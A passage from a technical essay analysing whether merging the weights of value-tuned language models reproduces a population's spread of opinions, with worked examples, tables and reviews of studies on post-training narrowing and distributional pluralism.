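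The hypothesis behind rewarded soups is that, for each blend of rewards, some merge is the best model. Shi and colleagues prove that this can fail. Their Theorem 2 assumes that each model is exactly the best for its own reward, given a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For the Kullback-Leibler penalty and nearly all the related penalties in use, there are networks, rewards and priorities for which no weighted average of the models gives the best model.

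The proof for the Kullback-Leibler penalty uses a tiny network that chooses among three replies. The starting model gives each reply the same probability, and reward i is 1 for reply i and 0 for the others. With β = 1, the model tuned on reward i gives reply i a logit of 1 and the other two a logit of 0. The network multiplies two layers of weights, and merging scales both, so merging the three tuned models with coefficients λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ gives a model with logits λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

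For a user with priorities 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the ideal logits are t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for any number t, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To match them, the coefficients would have to be √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). Even at t = 0, these sum to about 1.4, but the coefficients have to sum to 1. So no merge is ideal for this user, while MOD gives exactly the right probabilities.

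However, the merge comes close to the ideal. Coefficients of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 give the three replies probabilities of 27%, 29% and 44%. The ideal probabilities are 23%, 32% and 45%, so the total variation distance is 0.04. The theorem removes the guarantee behind merging, but it doesn't show that real merges lose much.

This failure also disappears if the coefficients don't have to sum to one. Xu and colleagues' MVA drops that requirement, so it could use 0, 0.58 and 0.82 here and match the ideal exactly, provided that the starting network's weights are all zero, which fits the example. Dropping the requirement wouldn't work for every network, but it shows that part of the gap comes from the merging method rather than from merging itself.

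Shi and colleagues also give an example in which merging fails for a reason unrelated to values. In a language model's attention layers, two sets of weights called queries and keys are multiplied together, so reversing the sign of both leaves the output unchanged. They reversed both signs in the last two layers of one of two tuned models. MOD was unaffected because that model's predictions did not change, but the merged models got noticeably worse. Models lightly tuned from the same base rarely differ in this way.

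### What it costs to keep the models apart

MOD runs every model for each token of the reply, so three objectives take about three times as much computing as one model, and twenty groups would take about twenty times as much. Memory is a smaller problem because, as Shi and colleagues suggest, the models can be LoRA adapters that share a base model.

Feng and colleagues estimate that Modular Pluralism needs much less computing. They use a model with 405 billion weights as a stand-in for GPT-4, whose size is not public, and calculate that six community models with 7 billion weights each add 6 × 7 / 405 = 10.4% to the computing. In steerable mode, they estimate that one community model adds 1.7%.

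Both figures are probably too low. In steerable mode, the large model chooses among finished comments, so all six community models have to run first. In distributional mode, the large model reads the question six times, once with each comment, but the estimate counts only the community models. The percentage also depends on having a very large main model. With Llama-2-13B, which Feng and colleagues used in their main experiments, the same calculation gives 42/13, so the community models use more than three times as much computing as the main model. The user also has to wait for the comments before the reply begins.

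The table compares the methods for n value-tuned models that share a base.

| Method | Model runs per token of the reply | What the operator keeps loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed merge | 1 | One model |
| Family of merges | 1 | One set of weights for each blend in use |
| One model drawn at random per conversation | 1 | The base and n adapters |
| MOD | n | The base and n adapters |
| Modular Pluralism, Overton | 1, after n comments | The large model, the small base and n adapters |

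The case for merging is strongest on running cost. A merged model costs the same to run whether it combines two models or twenty. For a service with millions of users, a gain of a few per cent in reward from keeping the models separate may not justify tripling the cost of every reply.

Merging has less of an advantage if users want many different blends. A thousand users with a thousand blends need a thousand merges, and an operator can't easily batch requests that use different weights. With MOD, all the users share the same n models, and only the priorities used to combine the models' outputs differ.

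Kim and Lee's MAPES shows how a merge could keep some of the benefit of combining outputs. In final training, its scores improved with a penalty that pulls the merged model towards the combination MOD would use with equal priorities. The developer runs all four adapters during training, and users run only the merged model. However, that model imitates the combination for only one set of priorities, and changing them would require retraining.

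## Does averaging weights average the answers?

Drawing at random between group models gives a population's mixture of answers, and multi-objective decoding gives the geometric pool. Merging averages the models' weights, so it gives neither directly. But if tuning has changed the weights only a little, the merged model's answers should be close to the geometric pool, which can be far from the mixture when groups disagree strongly.

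### From weights to logits

Let z(θ) be the list of logits that a model with weights θ gives to the possible answers to a question. Each value-tuned model has weights θ₀ + τᵢ. If τᵢ is small, the logits change roughly in proportion to it:

z(θ₀ + τᵢ) ≈ z(θ₀) + Jτᵢ,

where J is a matrix that records how much each logit responds to a small change in each weight. A merge changes the base weights by Σᵢ λᵢτᵢ. If the coefficients sum to one, then

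z(θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢτᵢ) ≈ z(θ₀) + Σᵢ λᵢJτᵢ ≈ Σᵢ λᵢz(θ₀ + τᵢ).

The merge's logits are therefore close to the weighted average of the separate models' logits, and averaging logits gives the geometric pool. A population made up of groups answers as a mixture, so the merge has the wrong target. (Cao and colleagues' sum of logits is a different case, because it describes one person with several attributes.)

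Rame and colleagues similarly prove that merging two models approximates ensembling them, which means taking the weighted average of their predictions. They expand each model's prediction around the merged weights. The merged weights lie on the line between the two models, so the first-order terms cancel when weighted by the merging coefficients. The remaining error is at most proportional to the square of the distance between the models.

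The lemma doesn't specify whether a "prediction" is a logit or a probability. The difference matters because averaging probabilities gives the mixture. The same expansion works for both, so the lemma can't show which one a merge approximates. But when the models are close enough for the lemma to be accurate, the choice makes little difference, because the gap between the two pools also shrinks with the square of the distance between the models. The table shows this for a yes/no question and two equal-sized groups.

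| Share answering yes in each group | Mixture | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 65% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 50% and 90% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 50% and 99% | 74.5% | 90.9% |
| 10% and 90% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

In the third row, the nearly unanimous group outweighs the evenly divided one, because the geometric pool gives more influence to people who are more certain, whereas the mixture counts everybody equally. The two methods match in the fourth row only because the two groups are mirror images.

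For larger changes, there are two reasons to expect logits to behave more linearly than probabilities. First, probabilities can't exceed 100%. If tuning raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90%, doubling the change to the weights would give 130% if probabilities changed linearly, but 98.8% if logits did. Second, Shi and colleagues point out that if tuning changes only a final linear layer, merging the weights is equivalent to combining the logits. The geometric pool is then exact, however far apart the models are.

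### Where the approximation fails

Most tuning changes many layers, and a change in one layer alters the effect of changes in the others. In the two-layer network from Shi and colleagues' proof, merging a tuned model with a coefficient of 0.5 halves the change in each layer. The logit of the tuned model's favoured reply then falls from 1 to 0.25, whereas averaging the logits would give 0.5.

The approximation also depends on how far apart the models are. Rame and colleagues expect models tuned on fully opposed rewards to end up further apart, which could break linear mode connectivity. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the groups whose mixture and geometric pool differ most. Longer tuning need not ruin a merge, since the merges still scored well when they doubled the length of training for news summaries and image captions, though they checked only the scores.

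Song and Zheng's bound on the error of an average offers little reassurance here because it assumes both models have nearly minimized the same loss, whereas a model of residents and a model of drivers minimize different losses.

Merges that aren't plain averages can depart from the geometric pool even when the models are close. Kim and Lee's merge moved sharply away from all four of its adapters before further training brought it back.

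None of these failures would be likely to produce the mixture by accident. For that, the merged logit for each answer y would have to equal

log Σᵢ λᵢPᵢ(y),

up to a constant that is the same for every answer. The network's nonlinear layers would have to bend the logits by just the right amount on each question, and nothing in the training of the separate models encourages this.

### How a minority answer becomes the majority answer

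Suppose half of a city's people live in the centre and half drive in. Among residents, 90% would expand car-free streets broadly (A), 9.9% would expand them with exemptions (B) and 0.1% would keep current access (C). Among drivers, the figures for A and C are swapped. A developer has two models, each matching one group perfectly, and merges them with equal weight. If the merge gives the geometric pool, the merged model's answers are as follows.

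| Source of the answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Drivers | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |
| The city (mixture) | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Equal merge (geometric pool) | 19% | 62% | 19% |

The geometric average of 90% and 0.1% is 3%, while that of 9.9% and 9.9% is 9.9%. Rescaling the averages to sum to one makes B the majority answer, although only one person in ten chose it. The merged model's total variation distance from the city's answers is 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.45 for either group's model alone. Under greedy decoding, the merged model would always answer B.

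A geometric pool rewards answers that neither group rules out, which explains why merging can work well for blending helpfulness with harmlessness.

The result also depends on probabilities that are too small for most surveys to measure. If 1% of each group, rather than 0.1%, chose the other group's favourite answer, and 9% chose B, the geometric pool would give B only 32%, and its distance from the city's answers would fall from 0.52 to 0.23. In a sample of 1,000 drivers, that change means ten people choosing A instead of one. A tuned model's probabilities for such rare answers depend heavily on the details of its training, so two developers with almost identical group models could get very different merges.

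Changing the coefficient doesn't solve the problem. Any coefficient strictly between 0 and 1 gives B more than 9.9%. The closest match to the city gives one group about two thirds of the weight, and the total variation distance is still 0.40. If the residents get the larger coefficient, the answers are 45% A, 50% B and 5% C. A, the residents' favourite, then has the right share, but C, the drivers' favourite, has almost disappeared.

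### Different questions need different coefficients

When a question has only two possible answers, some coefficient always gives the right total, but that coefficient differs between questions. Suppose residents make up 70% of the city and drivers 30%, and the city asks two yes/no questions. The table shows how a merged model would answer if it produced the geometric pool, with λ as the residents' coefficient.

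| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents answering yes | 90% | 99% |
| Drivers answering yes | 10% | 40% |
| The city | 66% | 81.3% |
| Merge with λ = 0.7 | 71% | 96% |
| Coefficient that matches the city | 0.65 | 0.375 |

Setting the coefficient to the residents' share of the population matches the city's answer tolerably on the first question but misses by nearly 15 points on the second. The residents are almost unanimous on the second question, so their logit is large (about 4.6, against −0.4 for the drivers) and dominates the average. Matching the city's answer there requires a much smaller coefficient.

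No single coefficient fits both questions. A coefficient of 0.375 would give 37% on question 1, turning a clear majority for "yes" into a majority for "no". The best compromise is about 0.55, which misses both targets by about ten points. The developer could fit a separate coefficient for each question, but she would need to know the city's answers in advance.

If the coefficients don't have to sum to one, the developer has a second number to adjust, which might be enough to fit two questions. But a survey may contain hundreds of questions, and each one adds a target without adding a coefficient.

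Wu and Bodhwani warn that the effect of equal weighting depends on how a developer divides people into components, because splitting one perspective into two can double its influence. If a developer trains one model of older residents, one of younger residents and one of drivers, then merges them equally, residents get two thirds of the weight. Weighting by population shares can correct this in a mixture, but a merge would still have the errors that come from averaging logits.

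### Whole replies

A survey answer may take one token, but a reply that argues for a policy takes hundreds. A mixture of whole replies behaves like the random draw, in which one group's model writes the entire reply. The probability of a reply made of the tokens s₁, s₂, …, s_T is

P(s₁ … s_T) = Σᵢ λᵢ Πₜ Pᵢ(sₜ | s₁ … sₜ₋₁).

To get the same result one token at a time, a system would have to adjust how much weight it gives each group's model as it writes. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the residents' model opens with "expand" 90% of the time while the drivers' model does so 10% of the time. Once a reply has opened with "expand", there is a 90% probability that it came from the residents' model, so that model should get 90% of the weight for the next token. A merge can't make this adjustment because its coefficients are the same at every token.

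Suppose the next choice is the main reason. Whatever the opening, the residents' model picks air quality 90% of the time and parking 10%, and the drivers' model does the reverse. In the mixture, 18% of replies pair one group's usual opening with the other group's usual reason. If a system instead blends the two models equally at every token, this share is 50%, whether it averages the probabilities or multiplies them. The overall shares of each opening and each reason are correct in both cases, so checking them separately would not reveal the problem.

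This example probably exaggerates the incoherence, because a real model's predictions depend on the text so far. If a reply begins "The city should expand car-free streets because", even the drivers' model will probably continue with reasons for expansion. A merged model may therefore write a consistent argument for one side, though averaging doesn't guarantee this. The proportion of replies on each side will still depend on the pooled probabilities of the opening words.

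Token-by-token blending also differs from a geometric pool of whole replies, which Shi and colleagues' derivation calls for. For example, two models might each give two openings a probability of 50%. After the first opening, the models give identical probabilities to every continuation. After the second, there are two possible continuations, and one model gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives them 10% and 90%. The geometric pool of whole replies uses the first opening 62.5% of the time, because it favours replies that are likely under both models throughout. Token-by-token blending uses each opening half the time, because it chooses the opening without taking the continuations into account. A merged model computes logits only for the next token, so the derivation predicts that it will behave like token-by-token blending.

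### What the experiments show

The scores in merging experiments indirectly test this. If a merged model's replies were a mixture of the separate models' replies, its average score on each reward would be the weighted average of their scores. On a plot of two rewards, every mixture of two models would therefore lie on the straight line between them. In Rame and colleagues' language experiments, the merged models scored above that line, so their replies could not have been a mixture in any proportions.

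A merged model can score very differently from a mix of replies from the separate models. In *VC-Soup*'s test without filtering, using the helpfulness model for 81% of replies and the harmlessness model for the rest would match the merge's helpfulness score, but would score about −1.87 for harmlessness, compared with −0.010 for the merge. The merge's higher harmlessness score is useful for anyone who wants a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it means the merge did not reproduce the split between the two models.

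We would expect a geometric pool to produce scores above the line, but other distributions could produce them too. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison, between merged "value models" and an ensemble. These models predict expected future reward, which is what "value" means in reinforcement learning, and have nothing to do with a community's values.

Xie and colleagues use value models to steer a language model as it writes. For each candidate token s, they multiply the language model's probability by exp(γV(s)), where V(s) is the value model's score and γ sets the strength of the steering. They use two kinds. An explicit value model is a network trained to predict the reward that the finished reply will get if it continues with s. An implicit value model compares a tuned model with the reference model it started from:

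V(s) = log(P(tuned)(s) / P(reference)(s)).

With several objectives, a system can either run every value model and add their scores, scaled by the user's priorities, or average the value models' weights and run only the merged model. For implicit value models, adding the scores gives the logarithm of the geometric pool of the tuned models minus the logarithm of the reference model's probability. Comparing the two methods for these models therefore means comparing a weight average with a geometric pool.

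They found that merged models and ensembles performed similarly on three trade-offs, using Llama-2-7B. The merged implicit model closely matched the ensemble when balancing helpfulness with harmlessness or humour, and did better when balancing the quality of summaries with their faithfulness. The explicit models gave similar results, although the ensemble was slightly ahead on helpfulness and humour. This is useful evidence because, as Xie and colleagues note, earlier work on merging as a substitute for ensembling mostly combined models trained for the same objective.

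But they compared average rewards, and two models can earn the same average reward while giving different answers. Xie and colleagues propose only that a merged value model ranks replies in a similar order to the ensemble, perhaps on a different scale. A change of scale alone can change how often a model gives each answer. If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question 60% of the time, doubling its logits raises this to 69% without changing which answer it prefers.

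Xie and colleagues also measured how often a change in the user's priorities moved every reward in the intended direction, and the merged value models did as well as the ensembles or better on all three trade-offs. They suggest that merging the weights produces a model that balances the objectives consistently, whereas separate models can conflict. The difference is an advantage for steering, but it also means that a merge and an ensemble aren't interchangeable.

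### One network can still represent a mixture

A defender of merging can reply that a single network can represent any mixture of answers. For the streets question, it only has to give A and C the same logit and B one about 1.5 lower, which yields 45%, 10% and 45%. Suh and colleagues trained one model directly on groups' answer shares, and it came fairly close to matching them. The problem is therefore with using averaging to find the right weights, and a different procedure might produce a single model with the right answers.

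One such procedure starts from the same group models. For each prompt, the developer picks one model at random, with probability equal to its group's population share, and collects its reply. She then tunes a single model on all the replies. Ordinary training pushes that model towards the mixture. Because it learns from complete replies, it can also learn which reasons usually follow which openings. This procedure requires an extra training run, and another each time the developer changes the population shares, so she loses some of the convenience that makes merging attractive.

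For multiple-choice questions, Kim and Lee's final training stage could do the same job if it pulled the merged model towards the average of the adapters' probabilities instead of the average of their logits. For longer replies, this change would not be enough, because using fixed weights at every token would mix the groups' views within a reply.

If the developer has each group's original answers, she can train one model on all of them and skip the group models. The case for merging is stronger when the data must stay private. Rame and colleagues suggest that people could train models on their own private data and combine only the weights. Sampling replies from the group models and training on them would still work in that case, because it doesn't require the groups' data.

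### A direct test

Rame and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues don't compare a fixed merge's answer shares with those of the mixture and the geometric pool. That comparison would need only two adapters and some survey questions with published results for each group.

The developer would tune one adapter on each group's answer shares, merge the adapters with the groups' population shares as coefficients, and ask all three models the same held-out questions. She would calculate the mixture and the geometric pool from the two group models' probabilities and measure how far the merge is from each. Using the models' probabilities rather than the survey's keeps a badly tuned group model from distorting the result. She would compare the merge with the real population separately.

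The choice of questions matters most, because where groups differ only slightly, the mixture and the geometric pool are almost identical and any merge will match both. On the first question in the yes/no example, the mixture predicts 66% and the geometric pool 71%, which separates them only weakly. On the second, they predict 81% and 96%, a much clearer separation. Questions with three or more options are also useful, especially if the two groups have different favourites but share a second choice.

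Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model's results can differ depending on whether the developer reads its probabilities for the option letters, samples its answers or asks it to report percentages. The developer should therefore use the same method for all three models, and should also shuffle the order of the options and allow for sampling error in the survey.

She should also report more than one measure of distance. One is log loss, the average of −log P(y) over the city's answers, where lower is better. In the three-option example, using natural logarithms, it is 3.39 for either group's model, 1.55 for the geometric pool and 0.95 for the mixture. By this measure, merging is much better than using one group's model, which gives the other group's favourite answer almost no probability. By total variation, merging is slightly worse. A study that reported only log loss, and compared the merged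 model only with the models that went into it, would make merging look successful.

Finally, the developer could repeat the test with adapters from several points in training. If the derivation is right, the merge should stay close to the geometric pool while the adapters are small and drift away from it as they grow. If the merge were closer to the mixture on questions where the two differ, the linear approximation for logits would be wrong for language models, and a fixed merge would be a much better model of a population than argued here.

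## Does value tuning leave a spread of answers to merge?

The calculations so far have assumed that each group's model answers in the same proportions as its group. Suppose 60% of drivers would keep current access to the streets (C) and 40% would expand the car-free area with exemptions (B), but the model tuned on their preferences always answers C. Tuning has then removed the drivers' disagreement before the developer merges the models, and no choice of coefficients can recover it.

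This can distort the result for the whole city. Suppose that the city-centre residents, an equally large group, split 60% for broad expansion (A) and 40% for B. The city as a whole then splits 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C, so B is the most popular answer. If each model always gives its group's favourite, a developer who keeps the models separate and picks one at random gets A half the time, C half the time and B never. The total variation distance from the city's split is 0.40, all of it caused by tuning.

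### Why tuning towards approval favours the majority

Developers usually train reward models on the assumption that the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. If 60% of drivers prefer C to B, C's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the split can be recovered from the rewards. But a model tuned only to maximize reward always answers C, because answering B even occasionally would lower its average reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this result as a theorem and calls it "preference collapse".

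When tuning maximizes the reward R minus the usual penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model P₀, the best model is P(y) ∝ P₀(y) exp(R(y)/β), as Shi and colleagues derive. If P₀ gives B and C equal probability, the odds of C after tuning are 1.5^(1/β). At β = 1, the model answers C 60% of the time, as the drivers do. At β = 0.5 it answers C 69% of the time, and at β = 0.1, 98%. Direct preference optimization has the same optimum.

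Setting β to 1 doesn't always solve the problem. If the starting model already answers C 80% of the time, tuning at β = 1 raises this to 86%, although only 60% of drivers chose C. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, designed so that the tuned model's answers follow the proportions the reward model implies. The method needs this property only for questions of opinion, since a model should answer arithmetic correctly even when many people get it wrong.

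### Models before and after post-training

Post-training is all the tuning that turns a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. Researchers can measure its effect by comparing the model before and after.

In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues compared pretrained and assistant versions of LLaMA, LLaMA 2, Gemma and GPT-3 on questions from international surveys and a personality test. The assistant version was further from people's answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, and the researchers could not confirm that their two GPT-3 models were versions of the same one. Gemma's Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers was 0.36 for the pretrained version and 0.52 for the assistant. Americans' and Japanese people's answers are only 0.26 apart on the same measure, so even the pretrained model was a poor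 substitute for an American sample. The assistant versions also had lower entropy, meaning they concentrated their probability on fewer answers.

The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs on 59 questions about the economy that the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2019. Each model answered as an interviewee, in its own words, 100 times per question, and another language model matched the replies to the survey options. They also asked each model to state the percentages directly, and ran both tests for the general public and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers.

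| Model | Sampled replies, pretrained | Sampled replies, assistant | Stated percentages, pretrained | Stated percentages, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

An even split over the options scores 0.271. The pretrained models' sampled replies were therefore only about as close to the public as an even split, and the assistants' replies were much further away, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the assistants at a temperature of 1.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values make its choices more random.

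The assistants also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the pretrained models shrank them to about 70%. Exaggeration would especially hurt a merge of group models, because the geometric pool differs more from the mixture as the differences between groups grow.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions as individual respondents from twelve countries, using a short description of each person. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means the spreads are equal. The pretrained Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, meaning its answers varied more than the real ones. The ratio fell to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and was 0.60 at the end of post-training. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.65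 and Gemma 4 31B scored 0.69, but Ziaei didn't test their pretrained versions, so these two figures don't show that tuning narrowed the spread.

Outside researchers can't compare the largest commercial models with their pretrained versions, because companies don't release those versions. The evidence that post-training narrows answers is good for open models up to 70 billion weights, including some recent ones, but applying it to the largest models is an extrapolation.

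Narrowing isn't always harmful. *SimBench* (2025) reports that instruction tuning brought models closer to people on questions where most people agree, and moved them further away where people disagree. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8.

All of these studies examine general post-training, which trains models to win the approval of an average rater. Tuning on one group's preferences could narrow the answers more or less than that. But merging projects, including Rame and colleagues', often start from a model that has already had some general post-training.

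### From taking a side to presenting both

An assistant's answers can also become more uniform because it stops choosing between the options. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked Llama 2 7B and its chat version 434 controversial yes/no questions and sampled five replies to each. GPT-4 then classified each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The pretrained model usually took one side, whereas the chat version answered "both" much more often and was more consistent across its five replies.

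Lake and colleagues argue that much of the apparent loss is an improvement. The chat version's replies were about eleven times as long as the pretrained model's, and one reply often covered points that the pretrained model spread across several. On a second set of open-ended questions, the content missing from the chat version's replies was mostly unhelpful. The researchers also got the pretrained model to write replies very similar to the chat version's just by adding examples and hints to its prompt.

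By the definitions used here, the chat version lost distributional pluralism and gained some Overton pluralism, which makes it worse for simulating a survey. If the residents' model and the drivers' model both reply that there are good arguments on each side, their merged model will probably do the same, and a council that polls it won't learn how many people hold each view.

The count of stances comes from one small model released in 2023. Grief-Albert and colleagues show that newer assistants still match survey answers poorly when sampled, but they didn't record how often the assistants avoided taking a side.

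### Tuning data and the views that raters never see

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*) traced the loss of output diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage. They generated 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

One line of models, which learned to reason step by step by imitating two other models, lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and finished with 38%. A second line, trained on more varied data, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% during direct preference optimization, and finished with 34%. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes many about values, the first line lost 78%.

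A third line skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. It kept 93% of the variety, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning on values would be safe. Judges preferred its stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time, so the training had probably changed little in creative writing.

Supervised fine-tuning of the second line started from the already narrowed first line. Training on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety, so narrowing can be partly reversed, and the data matter as well as the method.

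Preference data are also limited because raters can only choose among the responses they see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses to everyday prompts. The responses were written to reflect different values. Some were secular and others traditional, while some favoured self-expression and others favoured economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values. People's choices varied widely within every country.

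Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side and matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. The researchers report that 60–80% of sets of four sampled responses contained no traditional response or no survival response. Their averages are slightly worse, with a traditional response in 15% of sets and a survival response in 30%. Another language model classified the responses, with 80–91% accuracy on labeled examples.

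Suppose a developer asks religious users to choose among four secular replies to a message about bereavement. Their choices will show which reply they dislike least, but a model tuned on those choices will not learn what a religious reply would have said. Zhang and colleagues tested this with several tuning methods on PRISM's prompts. The methods struggled to learn any of the four value positions from ordinary samples, even when the samples came from 21 models.

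A simple prompt made the candidate responses more diverse. When the researchers asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", 60% of the sets included a traditional response and 53% included a survival response. Every tuning method then learned the values better. A developer who wants to merge models of different communities should therefore first check that the candidate responses are diverse.

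### Three ways to measure a model's answers

Wu and Bodhwani warn that reading a model's option probabilities, sampling its answers and asking it for percentages can give different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared these methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, using political opinions, international surveys and people's interest in particular books. To sample answers, they asked the model for 30 in a single reply. The table shows each method's average total variation distance from the real groups' answers.

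| Model | Option probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

An even split scores 0.363. Every model scored worse than that when judged by its option probabilities and better when judged by its stated percentages. In a simpler test, Meister and colleagues told a model the exact odds of a biased coin and asked it to simulate a flip. Its probabilities for heads and tails were badly wrong, although it could state the odds or write a sequence of flips in roughly the right proportions.

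These models are old, but Grief-Albert and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. The assistants they tested were much better at stating percentages than at producing varied replies, and usually better at stating percentages than the pretrained versions were. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on stated percentages, had the lowest error at 0.142.

Distributional pluralism is defined by how often the model itself gives each answer, so a model that correctly reports that 40% of drivers choose B but answers C every time isn't distributionally pluralistic. A developer who needs only the numbers can combine the stated percentages for each group into the mixture, as she could with the predictions of Suh and colleagues' model. If she needs to simulate drivers in conversation, the replies themselves have to vary.

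Calibration can reduce the differences between methods. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, trained a regression on known human answers to correct a model's percentages. Averaged over five models, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better, the correction raised repeated sampling from 64.0 to 84.6 and stated percentages from 80.1 to 85.1. It helped some groups and hurt others. Because it changes only the reported percentages, a merged model corrected this way would write the same replies as before.

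Rephrasing the prompt also shifts untuned models' answer distributions considerably, while models tuned on survey data are more stable, according to *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025). A small difference between a merged model and its component models therefore means little if it is measured with a single phrasing.

### Tuning that keeps the disagreement

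Training can avoid this narrowing. PARADE and the model that Suh and colleagues trained on SubPOP both learned from survey answers, and both came much closer to real populations than prompting did. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to build a general method that keeps variety, using data from more than 40 sources, including opinions, preferences and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source, such as one person's survey answers. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. For the first output, it does best by giving each possible output a probability that matches how likely it is. For later outputs, it also has to adjust to the ones it has already seen.

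In tests of three model families on seven held-out data sets, the assistant versions were further from the target distributions than the pretrained versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did better than the pretrained versions in 10 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. On international survey questions, Gemma 3 12B's Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution was 0.094 when pretrained, 0.270 as an assistant and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning.

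In one ablation, Spectrum Tuning started from the assistant's weights instead of the pretrained ones. The average divergence was the same, 0.069, compared with 0.228 for unmodified assistants. A developer whose starting model already gives too narrow a range of answers may therefore be able to widen that range before making group models from it.

However, these models are generally worse than ordinary assistants at tasks with one correct answer, and they don't always follow precise instructions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that good chat and a faithful spread of answers might conflict so deeply that developers will need a separate model for each. The method is also limited here because it produces one model that adapts to a prompt, not a set of group models, and the researchers didn't merge anything.

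Tuning on survey data does not by itself preserve the spread of answers. Ziaei tuned a 70-billion-parameter assistant on World Values Survey answers by direct preference optimization, using the real answer as the preferred response. Accuracy on individual respondents rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria, it was 0.11. Sampling at a temperature of 1 instead of always taking the most probable answer changed only 3.7% of the answers, so the model must have given its top answer a probability of about 96% on average, although that answer was right only 58% of the time.

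Cross-entropy training on answers, which Suh and colleagues and Spectrum Tuning use, rewards a model for matching the proportions of answers in its training data. Preference optimization rewards it for favouring one answer over another, and the formula with β shows how this can turn a modest majority into near certainty. Ziaei's supervised run on a smaller model narrowed the answers less (from 0.73 to 0.68), which fits this account, but Ziaei didn't measure how varied that model's answers were when sampled.

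Ziaei also mixed answers from the narrowed model with answers from an unaligned one. On held-out data, this raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 overall, but only to 0.36 for Nigeria. Mixing resembles picking a model at random for each answer, and it adds variety without ensuring that the added answers are the ones Nigerians would give.

### Separating the loss from tuning and the loss from merging

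A poor match between a merge and a city could come from the tuning, the merging or both. The direct test described earlier measures only the loss from merging, as the distance between the merge and the mixture of the group models' answers. To measure the loss from tuning as well, a developer would add a second pair of group models, tuned from the same starting model on the same people's pairwise preferences instead of their answer shares, and compare each pair's mixture with the city. A merge's total variation distance from the city can't exceed its distance from its group models' mixture plus that mixture's distance from the city.

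The table applies this to the residents and drivers. Each group now gives 59% to its favourite, 40% to B and 1% to the other group's favourite. The faithful models match these shares. The narrowed models follow from the formula at β = 0.1 if the starting model favours no answer. The merges have equal coefficients and are assumed to give the geometric pool.

| Source of the answers | A | B | C | Total variation from the city |
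|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Faithful models, mixture | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| Faithful models, merged | 14% | 72% | 14% | 0.32 |
| Narrowed models, mixture | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0.38 |
| Narrowed models, merged | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

Tuning narrows each group's model until it gives only 2% to B and practically zero to the other group's favourite. Because both models still give B that 2%, merging them makes B the only answer. A developer who looked only at the merged model might conclude that tuning had made the groups' models too moderate, when it had made them less moderate.

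Better tuning alone would still leave a distance of 0.32, and keeping the narrowed models separate would leave 0.38. Only faithful tuning combined with an unmerged mixture reproduces the city's spread of answers.

Real models might differ from this calculation at either step, so the experiment is worth running. SubPOP could supply the answer shares, though a developer would have to collect the pairwise preferences. She should also include a second starting model without post-training. If the group models built on that one are also too narrow, her own tuning is responsible, but if only those built on the assistant are, the problem came from the assistant.

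## Can a merged model set out several views in one response?

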